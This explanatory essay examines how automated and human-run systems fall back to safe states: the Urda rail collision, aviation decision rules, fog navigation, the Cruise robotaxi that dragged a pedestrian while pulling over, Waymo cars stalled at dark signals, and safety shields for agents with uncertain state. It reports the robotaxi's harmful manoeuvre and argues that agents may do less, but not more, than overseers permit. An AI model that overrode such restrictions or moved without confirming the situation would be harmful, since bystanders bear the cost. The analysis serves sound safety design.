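At Adamuz, a track circuit missed a broken rail and nobody noticed the break for 22 hours. On 28 October 2026, farther north on the same Madrid–Seville line, a protection system failed and the control centre knew within a minute. Trains stopped, as the system's designers intended. The danger arose when the control centre let them move again. Twenty-two minutes after the failure, one high-speed train ran into the back of another outside Urda, in Toledo province. Infobae reports 69 deaths and more than a hundred injuries.

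The failed system was LZB, a German design that has supervised trains on Spanish high-speed track since 1992. Sur in English's *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* (2026) explains that LZB continuously monitors a train's speed and position, gives the driver instructions, and can brake the train if it exceeds its limits. When LZB is unavailable, trains can run in a restricted fallback mode called lateral-signal block working, or BSL (from *bloqueo de señalización lateral*). Drivers then follow lights beside the track, which normally let only one train into each section. A simpler device called ASFA can still brake a train in certain circumstances, but nothing supervises the train's speed continuously.

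### Twenty-two minutes

Two of the affected trains were heading from Madrid to Seville, an Iryo in front and an AVE, run by the state operator Renfe, behind it. The times below come from several sources. The newspaper El Mundo published data from the Iryo's recorder, which laSexta's *La caja negra del Iryo muestra que la maquinista trató de reportar* summarises. La Voz de Galicia's *Los audios del accidente de Urda reflejan que el personal de Atocha* (2026) reproduces calls between the drivers and the control centre at Atocha station in Madrid. El Español's *Historia de cuatro trenes parados* (2026) and Sáiz-Pardo's *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026) reconstruct the AVE's movements.

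| Time | AVE, behind | Iryo, ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8:31 | The driver reports the loss of LZB | The train has just lost LZB |
| 8:32 | Stops near kilometre 91 | Slows to 80 km/h and continues under BSL; the driver tries up to four times to reach Atocha before getting an answer |
| 8:36 | Receives an order to reset LZB and resume under BSL "with normal running" | Still moving |
| 8:39 | Standing | Stops at the entry signal for Urda, kilometre 118.8 |
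| 8:41 | Standing | The driver reports that she has stopped and receives almost the same order |
| 8:43 | Starts to move | The signal clears, but the LZB equipment on board won't restart |
| 8:47 | Averages 214 km/h | Standing |
| 8:48 | Running | The driver reports that she still can't restart; the controller tells her to go when she can |
| 8:51 | Averages 236 km/h near kilometre 111 | Standing |
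| 8:53 | Hits the Iryo | Standing |

According to the recorder data, the Iryo stopped more than two minutes after the AVE driver received his order, so it is slightly inaccurate to say, as people often do, that he was ordered to run at full speed towards a stationary train. But when the AVE set off, the Iryo had been standing for about four minutes, and the control centre had known for two minutes that it had stopped.

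Published figures for the impact speed differ. AITAT estimated 160 to 200 km/h in its first note and said the exact figure would have to come from the AVE's recorder. Some headlines give 200 km/h, which is the top of that range. In Bustos (2026), *La AITAT detalla el accidente de Urda en su primer informe*, the summary above the article gives 140 to 200 km/h but the text gives 160 to 200, so 140 is probably an error. The last speed in Sáiz-Pardo's reconstruction, 181 km/h, is an average between two positions, so it fits AITAT's range but doesn't narrow it.

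LZB's failure affected six trains along about 63 kilometres of line, although early reports said 90 kilometres.

### Why the changeover is dangerous

LZB and BSL divide the line into different sections. Suppose the lineside signals stand 20 kilometres apart, and LZB has let two trains into that stretch, 10 kilometres apart. This is safe while LZB supervises both. If it fails, both trains are in a single BSL section, which should hold only one train. The signal at the entrance will keep a third train out, but the rear train has already passed it, and the next signal is beyond the train in front. BSL can protect trains that enter a section under its own rules, but it cannot separate two that are already inside.

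AITAT made the same point after the collision. laSexta's *La AITAT aboga por implantar la marcha a la vista* reports its view that when a failure forces a line onto BSL, running conditions have to suit BSL's sections, and in particular staff must "check and regularise the position of the trains already on the line". Óscar Puente, then transport minister, said the Iryo was in the same section as the AVE and that there was a red signal. The inquiry still has to establish what the signals showed when the AVE resumed.

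La Voz de Galicia reports that an Adif instruction in force since February 2025 requires the section ahead to be free of trains before a train resumes under BSL after certain LZB failures. Spain's railway regulations also provide for running on sight after some losses of transmission. Together, these rules sensibly allow a train to run normally under the signals if staff can confirm that the section is clear, and require it to run on sight otherwise.

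Under Spanish practice that means no more than 40 km/h. The simple train used earlier needs about 110 metres to stop from that speed, compared with about 2.3 kilometres from 200 km/h. The AVE stopped about 27 kilometres behind the Iryo's final position. It covered that distance in roughly ten minutes, but would have needed about 40 minutes at 40 km/h.

### Refusing an order that allows too much

The control centre told at least three drivers to resume with normal running. The AVE driver asked "With normal running?" and the controller answered yes. The Iryo driver at Urda accepted the order, though her train never moved. El Español's *Puente describe el caos del control de Adif* (2026) quotes the minister's account of another driver, who objected that it could not be normal running and had to be running on sight. The controller replied, "Ah, yes, on sight." Sáiz-Pardo reports that investigators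 have confirmed the driver's refusal.

The AVE driver noticed the same problem, but he asked a question that the controller could answer by repeating the order. The other driver said what the order should have been, which made the controller compare the order with the rule. A stronger challenge would ask which trains are in the section ahead and how the control centre knows. An agent that doesn't get an answer can stay where it is or proceed on sight. In the published calls, nobody tells the AVE driver about the Iryo, and he could not have seen it from 27 kilometres away.

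For an autonomous agent, this suggests a discretion that works in one direction. The agent may do less than its overseer permits when the evidence doesn't support the full permission, but it may not do more, and it must obey an order to stop. If it is wrong to hold back, the usual cost is delay. If it could also overrule restrictions, its own mistakes could cause a collision. (This assumes that waiting is safe, which isn't true everywhere.)

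Refusal is still weak protection, since only one of these three drivers insisted on the right order. The correction also applied to only one train. If it came before the collision, it was a chance to check whether anyone else had received the same instruction, and that check would have identified the AVE.

Running on sight protects against mistakes that the driver has no reason to suspect. *Toledo train crash* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) describes an incident at Mataró, near Barcelona, in April 2019, when a storm had left signals at red. A controller authorised a train along a route that had not been set correctly. The driver was running on sight, saw that the points were in the wrong position, and stopped.

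### What the investigators recommended

On 7 November AITAT issued three recommendations, addressed to the state rail safety agency and Adif's high-speed subsidiary. La Región's *La investigación de Urda pide limitar la velocidad de los trenes* sets them out:

1. When a failure of the normal safety system forces a high-speed line onto BSL, orders to resume should provisionally require running on sight, until the organisations have revised their protocols.
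2. The control centres' protocols need revision, especially for the change to the fallback system and the later return to normal conditions.
3. The organisations should analyse the risks of that change and decide whether procedures, conditions of use, equipment or regulations need to change.

AITAT says these measures are preventive and do not imply any conclusion about the causes. By early December the inquiry was still at a very early stage and no hypothesis had been ruled out, according to El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda*. Six of the 15 posts in AITAT's railway section were vacant.

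Puente was more certain, attributing the collision to human error. He said the controller had acted on his own initiative and called the decision "inexplicable". The order does seem to have been wrong, because it conflicted with Adif's own instruction. But AITAT wants the protocols to cover this situation specifically, which suggests that the existing ones may not have been clear enough. At least three trains received the order, which also makes it hard to treat as an isolated slip. Sáiz-Pardo reports that investigators want to know whether instructions or pressure influenced the controller. He has declined to testify, according to RTVE's *La Comisión de Accidentes Ferroviarios advirtió en 2025 de "carencias sistémicas"* (2026). The title refers to a warning about systemic shortcomings in communications with trains, made a year before the collision.

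Diario de Bergantiños' *La Aitat recupera las cajas negras de los trenes accidentados en Urda* (2026) reports that AITAT's first note describes a possible chain of faults, instructions and actions in which none of the necessary barriers worked. Human error might explain the order, but not why nothing else stopped the train.

On 13 November the rail safety agency recommended that a second qualified person validate critical orders in degraded operation before staff issue them, and that an auditable record show who checked what and when. El Español's *Seguridad Ferroviaria impulsa la doble validación en el control del tráfico* (2026) says that infrastructure managers have six months to submit a plan that covers the extra staff they need.

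This will help only if the second person also checks the positions of the trains, preferably on the track display rather than from the first controller's account. Several people at Atocha were already discussing the AVE's order while the driver waited. In the transcript in La Región's *La conversación entre el centro de control y el maquinista* (2026), they debate whether to use the standard message for disconnecting LZB or the one for disconnecting and reconnecting it. A second person who confirmed only the choice of message would have missed the hazard too.

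### Withdrawing and restoring permission

Losing a monitor should withdraw every permission that relied on it. This is easy only if someone has recorded in advance which permissions rely on which monitor. For example, a delivery robot that loses its rear camera can still drive forwards, but it should no longer be allowed to reverse. At Urda the withdrawal worked, because trains stopped or slowed when they lost LZB. A single spoken order then restored the permission by having the equipment reset, moving the train onto BSL and letting it run at normal speed. Each of these three steps needed its own justification, and only the speed depended on knowing where the Iryo was.

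To resume safely, an agent needs evidence that is still current when it moves. The AVE's order was seven minutes old when the train set off. Even if someone had believed at 8:36 that the Iryo would soon be out of the way, that belief was no longer justified after 8:41, when the Iryo driver called to report that she was standing at Urda. If orders expired after five minutes, like the timed sections of an ETCS authority, the AVE driver would have had to ask again before moving, just after that call.

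New evidence should also count against permissions already in use. At 8:48, when the Iryo driver called again, the AVE was probably still more than 15 kilometres away. At 8:51 it was nearly 8 kilometres away, and a train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 3.2 kilometres to stop from 236 km/h. An order to brake would therefore have worked until about a minute before the impact. Atocha numbered its orders, 773 for the AVE and 775 for the Iryo, so it had a record of what it had permitted. But it had no step that made staff check that record whenever a train reported that it could not move.

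Returning to normal operation is a separate decision from resuming in fallback mode. While the AVE driver waited, the controller told him that colleagues expected a repair, and the staff chose the message to "reconnect" partly because they expected the train to pick up LZB again beyond Urda. An expected repair provides no evidence about the track before Urda. Even after a repair, a restarted monitor has no readings from the outage, so the absence of alarms means little until someone has tested the monitor and it has covered the whole area again. Until then, the agent should stay in fallback mode.

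### Pressure to get moving

Nobody has shown that pressure to avoid delay influenced the order at Urda, but that pressure was foreseeable. On 5 October, Iryo's chief executive in Spain told a Senate committee that his drivers had reported LZB failures to Adif as the line's most frequent problem. He said the train stops each time and takes a long time to reconnect, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *El AVE chocó contra el Iryo a al menos 160 km/h*. Anyone planning for such a failure could have predicted that several full trains would be stopped and that the control centre would get more calls than it could answer.

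Controllers quoted in El Español's *Los controladores de Adif culpan a Puente* (2026) say managers press them to avoid delays, and that the pressure has grown since Adamuz because of the damage to high-speed rail's image. Their union says one controller had to transmit 104 formal messages in a single shift. The controllers and the union both have an interest in blaming working conditions, but investigators can check the number of messages.

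Repeated faults can also lead staff to use exceptional procedures routinely. In February 2019 two trains collided head-on near Castellgalí, in Barcelona province, killing a driver. Sáiz-Pardo reports that investigators found that nine of the 12 earlier departures they examined were irregular, because controllers regularly used exceptional procedures that skipped mandatory checks. The controllers had also dismissed a correct "occupied" indication as false. The drivers' union blamed time pressure for such practices, but the investigators did not list it as a cause.

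It is best to decide before a failure how much delay to accept. AITAT's provisional rule does this by making running on sight the default, so a controller with six trains waiting doesn't have to choose it or defend it. An operator can also plan the timetable and staffing for the 40-minute crawl and promise not to discipline a driver who insists on it.

The default also has drawbacks. In March 2024, trains kept running on 35 kilometres of the Valladolid–León line while its signals were stuck at red, and drivers had to stop, ask for authorisation and proceed under restrictions. The drivers' union called this "exporting risk", because drivers had to do work that the safety system normally does. The objection is fair when operators run a timetable this way for hours, but much weaker when they only want to move a few stranded trains to the next station and hold the others back until the line is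 clear.

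## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

The Iryo train at Urda was standing still when the AVE hit it. A stationary train is safe only if someone keeps the next one away. The rule "when in doubt, stop" works only if being stationary is a safe state, meaning a condition in which the agent can remain without causing harm, and if the agent can stop in time. Both are usually true on a railway with working signals. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so the aviation industry had to work out other safe states and decide in advance when a crew must choose them.

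### Take-off and landing

During take-off, the safe state changes while the aircraft is still on the runway. Before each departure, an airliner's crew calculates a decision speed called V1. If an engine fails at or below V1, the crew brakes, because the aircraft can still stop on the remaining runway. Above V1, the aircraft would run off the end if the crew tried to stop, but it can climb with one engine out, so the crew continues the take-off.

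For a landing in cloud, the corresponding limit is the decision altitude. If the crew can't see the runway or its approach lights by then, they must go around, which means adding power, climbing and following a published path clear of obstacles. On a common type of approach, the decision altitude is 200 feet above the runway. At 140 knots on the usual 3-degree slope, an aircraft descends at about 12 feet per second, so the crew decides about 16 seconds before the aircraft would reach the ground. The aircraft sinks a little farther before it starts to climb, and the approach's designers allow for that, much as ETCS allows for the time brakes take to build up.

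The logic is the same as in Gooch's rule about the ball at Reading station. If the crew can't see the runway, they go around, even without evidence that something is wrong with it. They have normally talked through the go-around before starting the approach, so they don't have to invent a plan in those 16 seconds.

Flying is only a temporary safe state, because it uses fuel. Suppose an airliner burns 2,400 kg of fuel an hour while circling and reaches its destination with 4,000 kg. It needs 1,500 kg to go around and fly to another airport, and must keep 1,200 kg in reserve, enough for 30 minutes. That leaves 1,300 kg, or about 32 minutes of circling. After that the crew has to leave for the other airport, even if the weather seems about to improve.

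### Collision avoidance near the ground

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) as a last defence against collisions. Wagner (2026) explains how it works in a presentation to the NTSB, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that reply to signals from other aircraft and radar. If an aircraft comes too close, TCAS gives a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for it. If the threat grows, TCAS gives a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend. Airlines train pilots to obey a resolution advisory immediately, but not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

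Pilots must obey a TCAS command even if a controller has told them to do something else. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew descended as TCAS commanded, while the other followed a controller's instruction to descend although its own TCAS was commanding a climb. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. At Urda, a driver could safely do less than the controller allowed, because a train has an obviously more cautious option. Neither climbing nor descending is more cautious in itself. The two aircraft have to do different things, and their TCAS units coordinate which does what.

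TCAS stops giving these commands near the ground, below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. It stops commands to descend at a slightly higher altitude, because they would be dangerous near the ground, but below these limits it suppresses commands to climb as well. Wagner describes the limits as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts, since aircraft routinely pass close to one another around airports and every unnecessary command could make a pilot abandon a normal landing.

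On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided at about 278 feet while the jet was landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died. TCAS had given the jet's crew a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, at about 450 feet, but it gave no command because the jet was already below the altitude limit for commands. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports the investigators' conclusion that TCAS worked as designed but "was ineffective in preventing the collision". The investigators say the crew would probably have obeyed a command, and that this might have prevented the accident.

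The advisory was of little use. It was a spoken "Traffic, traffic" with no direction, and both pilots were busy lining up with the runway. For the first 9 seconds after it sounded, the helicopter's lights were probably indistinguishable from the city lights behind the helicopter.

The investigators simulated the same encounter with ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS, and lowered its limit to 300 feet. This cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. They recommend that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study whether lower limits are feasible. That is the right next step because a simulation of one accident doesn't show how many normal landings the extra commands would interrupt.

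The helicopter was also not broadcasting its position. Most aircraft near large US airports must do this at least once a second through a system called ADS-B Out. This flight was exempt because the military considered its route sensitive, but the crew had apparently tried to switch the broadcast on. Wrong transponder settings had blocked it, probably since the transponder was installed in April 2023, and the Army had no regular check that would have found the error.

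The investigators found that this did not contribute to the collision. Radar was still tracking the helicopter, so the controller could see it, and the jet had no equipment to receive such broadcasts. In another simulation, the investigators gave the jet an alerting system that uses these broadcasts. The first alert came 59 seconds before the collision and gave the helicopter's direction and distance.

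Much earlier, controllers could have safely held the helicopter back or told the jet to go around. Instead they relied on visual separation, in which one pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and agrees to avoid it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice said he had the jet in sight. Without visual separation, the two aircraft would have had to stay 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. According to Homendy, always applying those distances would probably have meant frequent holds for helicopters and possibly frequent go-arounds for airliners, with more congestion and more work for controllers.

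NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) therefore emphasizes how the FAA and the Army managed the airspace. A helicopter flying along the river's eastern shore at the route's recommended maximum of 200 feet would have passed about 75 feet below a jet approaching that runway. With so little room, a safe landing depended on one pilot correctly identifying a set of lights at night.

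### Ships in fog

A ship takes a long time to stop, and once stopped it drifts with the wind and current. Rule 6 of the 1972 international collision regulations requires every vessel to keep at all times to a safe speed that lets it take effective action to avoid a collision and stop within a distance that suits the conditions. The crew has to judge that speed from the visibility, traffic, depth of water, wind and current, and how quickly the ship stops and turns, because the rule sets no figure in knots.

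Rule 6 also requires ships with radar to account for its limitations when setting a safe speed, including the possibility that it won't detect small vessels or ice at an adequate range. An empty screen therefore justifies going faster only with respect to hazards the radar can detect.

Rule 19 applies when ships can't see each other because of fog, heavy rain or similar conditions. In clear weather, one ship often has to keep its course while the other gives way. In fog neither can assume that the other has seen it, so both must act:

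- A power-driven ship keeps its engines ready to manoeuvre at once.
- If radar alone shows another vessel and a risk of collision is developing, the ship takes avoiding action in ample time. As far as possible, it avoids turning to port for a vessel ahead, unless it is overtaking that vessel.
- If the crew hears a fog signal ahead, or can't avoid coming close to a ship ahead, it slows to the minimum speed at which the ship will hold its course. If necessary, it stops the ship altogether. The fog signal doesn't require this if the crew has established that there is no risk of collision.

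The restriction on port turns helps ships that can't talk to each other make compatible choices. Two ships meeting head-on will separate if both turn to starboard, but may turn into each other if one turns to port. That happened in July 1956, under earlier rules, when the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* met off Nantucket. Each had seen the other on radar. The *Andrea Doria*, running through fog at close to full speed, turned to port and the *Stockholm* to starboard, and 51 people died in the collision.

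A rudder works only while water flows past it, so a stopped ship can't steer out of another's way. That is why the last item calls for slowing down rather than stopping, and why Rule 19 requires a complete stop only when necessary.

### A robotaxi that moved after it had stopped

A driverless car can stop within seconds almost anywhere, including places where it will block an ambulance or get hit from behind. So its designers have to decide whether it should stop at once or move out of traffic first. That choice went badly wrong in a San Francisco crash at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, which involved a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary.

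A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk, threw her into the robotaxi's path and fled. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled the sequence from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent:

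| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.78 s before | The woman enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0.3 s before | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 s | Impact; the software records a collision from the side |
| 0.23 s after | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
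| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling over according to where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who was involved. It mistook this collision for a side impact, so it chose to pull over. According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the map data also contributed by failing to show that the car was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over from that lane offered almost no benefit.

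The woman's feet and lower legs stayed in view of a camera on the car's left side, and the software briefly detected her legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them. The car's body hid much of the area beside and beneath it from the lidar (laser scanners). The spinning wheel was also a sign of her presence, but the software treated it as a problem with the car's motion. That still made the car stop sooner, when it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

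The software had classified her as a pedestrian directly ahead about two seconds before the car moved off. If it had kept a record of where people had been, it would not have needed to identify the legs. If no sensor showed her in the open after that, the software should have treated the space under the car as possibly occupied.

Cruise says the robotaxi "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian, but Koopman cites Exponent's calculation that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided any contact. Either way, Koopman argues, the car should have waited for remote staff before moving again. They connected no more than about three seconds after it first stopped, so the delay would have been short, and they would probably have understood what had happened. Quinn Emanuel quotes notes from Cruise's own interviews in which one operator recalled "ped flung onto hood of AV. You could see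 and hear the bumps".

The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise says its updated software would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by then, so if the estimate was right, the chance that such a collision would already have happened was between 5% and 40%. The true rate may well be near once every 10 million miles.

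Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over because its cars had been heavily criticised for stopping in the road and blocking traffic. That motive is plausible, and blocked streets do cause harm. But staying put after a collision requires only that other drivers notice the stopped car, while pulling over requires knowing that nobody is beside or under it, and the software did not have that information.

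### Waymo and the dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. In some cases, these delays added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service in the area, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

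Waymo hasn't said how many requests there were or how long cars waited, but a made-up example shows how quickly a backlog can form. Twenty workers who need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 a minute. Hardly any car waits if 10 requests arrive each minute, but if 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A real queue would stop growing once most of the fleet was in it. Waymo says the arrangement had worked in smaller outages, but a staff sized for cars with separate problems won't keep up when the whole fleet has the same problem at once.

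The delay mattered because the cars were waiting at dark junctions, where they blocked the people behind them. They also lacked the protected section that a train has behind it while it waits for an answer at a red signal. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing them could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

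Waymo says it is giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars should then send fewer questions, which would shorten the queue, and the information does give them better evidence that a signal is dark rather than hidden or misread. But the change removes some human checks at junctions that are more dangerous than usual. Waymo could also set a limit in advance, so that cars near an outage start parking when the average answer takes longer than, say, a minute. On the day, it suspended the service only after the outage had persisted and officials had urged people to stay off the streets.

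### What automated-driving rules call a safe stop

Both companies' cars were supposed to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, a driving automation standard from the engineering society SAE, which defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Koopman objects that the name is too strong, because the definition doesn't require the risk to be the lowest available, so a car stopped across a junction could meet it.

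The United Nations has moved from "minimal" to "mitigated" risk in its terms for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June. The draft uses the term "mitigated risk condition", and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposal from May to replace a remaining reference to a "minimal risk manoeuvre". "Mitigated" is more accurate because it means only that the risk is lower than it would have been. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object by the end of January 2027.

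The draft requires manufacturers to report any case in which a car needs to reach a mitigated risk condition but fails to. In April, SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that this rule didn't cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or one that comes into conflict with others on the way there. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place to stop. These gaps closely match what happened in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars stopped in bad places and Cruise's car did its damage on the way to a better one. A collision like Cruise's would presumably be reportable under other provisions, but a regulator that counts only failures to stop would learn little about either problem.

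### Choosing the safe state in advance

A command to stop a machine that is carrying something also needs to specify how to stop. If an electromagnet is holding a steel beam over a factory floor, cutting the power drops the beam. Industrial safety standards therefore distinguish emergency stops that cut power immediately from those that bring the machine to rest under control before cutting power. A third kind of stop keeps the power on. A crane may need to lower its load before it stops. A walking robot falls over if it loses power, so *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, groups balance protection and fall recovery with safety control. Software tasks can be just as hard to interrupt safely, for example when an agent has moved only half the records in a database.

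The design rule is therefore to choose a safe state before acting, and never to enter a situation from which the system can't reach one. Drivers already follow this rule at level crossings, where they wait until there is room on the far side. A car 4.5 metres long that crosses a 20-metre junction at 10 km/h spends about 9 seconds in it. Stopping during that time would block other traffic, so before the car enters, it should ask a remote worker any questions it has and see enough free space for itself beyond the junction.

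Airlines apply the same rule to whole routes. A twin-engined airliner must normally stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, flying on one engine, unless the airline has special approval for a longer limit. This makes some ocean routes longer on every flight, even though engines rarely fail.

Cruise had chosen a safe state in advance, and its car caused terrible injuries while trying to reach it. Each fallback therefore needs a stated condition for using it, and the agent needs another fallback for when it can't confirm that condition. After a collision, a car could pull over only if it has accounted for everyone it was tracking nearby. Otherwise it would stay where it is, turn on its hazard lights, and call for help. The last fallback should depend on as little information as possible, because the agent will use it when it has the least information.

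## Can actions be proved safe when the state is partly hidden?

A shield blocks any action that would cause a stated harm or make it unavoidable, much as a driver waits at a level crossing until there is room on the far side. With an accurate model of the world, a designer can prove that an agent behind such a shield never causes the harm. The proof is harder to get, and often less useful, when the agent doesn't know exactly which state it is in.

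### Five cells and a drop

A robot moves along a row of five cells, with a wall beyond cell 1 and a drop at cell 5. "Left" moves it one cell, unless it is already against the wall, in which case it stays put. "Right" moves it one or two cells, and the robot can't control which. If the robot always knows its cell, the shield permits "left" everywhere and "right" only in cells 1 and 2, where a single move right can take it no farther than cell 4.

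The shield also has to account for what the robot can do next. Suppose cell 4 is so icy that a robot there slides into the drop whatever it does. No action is safe there, so the shield must block "right" in cell 2 as well.

Without the ice, a robot that relies on a camera can fall if the camera sometimes mistakes cell 3 for cell 2. A shield that treats the camera's reading as the true cell will then permit "right", and the robot falls if it moves two cells. If the camera makes this mistake one time in ten, and half of all moves to the right cover two cells, a robot that tries to go right from cell 3 falls 5% of the time.

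The shield tracks the belief support, which here means every cell the robot might be in. It permits an action only if that action is safe in all of those cells and leaves a safe action available afterwards.

| Where the robot might be | "Right" could lead to | "Left" leads to | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 | Both |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 | Both |
| 3 | 4 or the drop | 2 | "Left" only |
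| 1 or 2 | 2, 3 or 4 | 1 | Both |
| 2 or 3 | 3, 4 or the drop | 1 or 2 | "Left" only |

The robot is allowed to move right when it knows it is in cell 2, but not when it could be in cell 2 or 3, however unlikely cell 3 is. In the second case, it can move left once, which puts it in cell 1 or 2, where it is allowed to move right again. Three moves left put it in cell 1 from anywhere on the row, because the wall stops it from going any further.

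A robot that doesn't know which cell it is in needs one action that is safe in every cell it could be in. Such an action may not exist, even when each cell has a safe action of its own. For example, if two neighbouring cells each have a drop on the outer side, only "right" is safe in the left-hand cell and only "left" is safe in the right-hand one. A robot that has to move and could be in either cell has no action that is safe in both. The shield therefore has to prevent the robot from becoming unsure which of the two cells it is in.

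### Computing the safe region

Let $B$ be the belief support. After the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $z$, the new support is

$$B' = \{\,s' : O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B\,\}$$

The safe region is the collection of sets from which the agent can avoid the harm indefinitely. The shield permits an action only if every observation that could follow leads to a set in this region.

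For a small model, a designer can find the region by elimination:

1. Start with every set that contains no harmful state.
2. Remove any set in which every action could lead outside the collection.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

On the five-cell row, cells 1 to 4 form 15 non-empty sets. None is eliminated, because "left" is always safe. The shield permits "right" in only three of them: {1}, {2} and {1, 2}.

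Elimination quickly becomes impractical because each additional state doubles the number of possible sets, and a model with 37 states has up to 137 billion. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) works backwards instead. It also requires the agent to reach a goal with probability one, since an agent could otherwise stay safe without ever reaching it. The program starts from the sets in which the agent has reached its goal. A constraint solver then looks for a simple policy that leads there from other sets without passing through a harmful state. The program adds each set for which the solver succeeds, and the enlarged collection becomes the target for the next round.

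This search can overlook a safe set, but it never includes an unsafe one, so its mistakes only make the shield stricter. It worked on models with billions of possible sets. The general problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any method's computing time grows exponentially in the worst case.

The shield needs a list of what can happen, but no probabilities. Carr and colleagues show how accurate the list of moves has to be. If the agent only has to avoid harm, the list may include moves that never happen, as long as it omits none that can. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the list must be exact, because otherwise the only route to the goal might depend on a move that doesn't exist.

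### Shields during learning

Carr and colleagues tested such shields in six simulated grid worlds, on agents that learn by trial and error. Without a shield, these agents would have to cause harm to learn to avoid it. In one world, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery has to cross a grid without running out of power. In another, an agent moves through a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds.

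The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation for one learning algorithm, averaged over the six worlds. Training lasted 5,000 episodes.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The theorem predicts the zeros, because the shields had a correct list of possible moves. They confirm that the software works, but they don't show how a shield performs when its model is partly wrong. More surprisingly, the agent in the last row, which gradually lost its shield, had mostly learned to make the same choices without it, though its safety was no longer guaranteed.

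A shield can also speed up learning. In the maze, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47, so it encountered rewards it could learn from. Telling the agent its belief support (the set of states it might be in) without restricting its actions helped less and did not prevent violations, because the support doesn't include where an action will take the agent.

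The shield helped little in a world where an agent has to reach a door without meeting a faster robot. It rarely had to block an action, and a shielded agent choosing at random reached the door only 8% of the time. In the rover's world, the shield was a disadvantage when episodes were very short. An unshielded rover could often reach its destination in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shield sent the rover back to recharge, which is correct if an empty battery is unacceptable.

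### When perception returns a set

These shields need a list of the observations each state can produce. That list is easy to write for a grid world, but no one can list every image a camera might return at each point on an airport taxiway. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) avoids modeling the images by adapting the perception system to return a set of states instead of a single best guess.

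Conformal prediction uses a set of calibration images for which the true state is known. The designer measures how poorly the neural network rates the true state in each image, then chooses a cut-off that would have kept the true state in, say, 95% of cases. For each new image, the system returns the set of all states that pass the cut-off. This set contains the true state with at least 95% probability, as long as new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

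The conformal shield permits an action only if an ordinary shield would permit it in every state in the set. If the camera on the five-cell row returns {2, 3}, "right" is blocked, as before. But this set comes from the latest image alone, and the shield doesn't check whether the next image might produce a set for which no action is safe.

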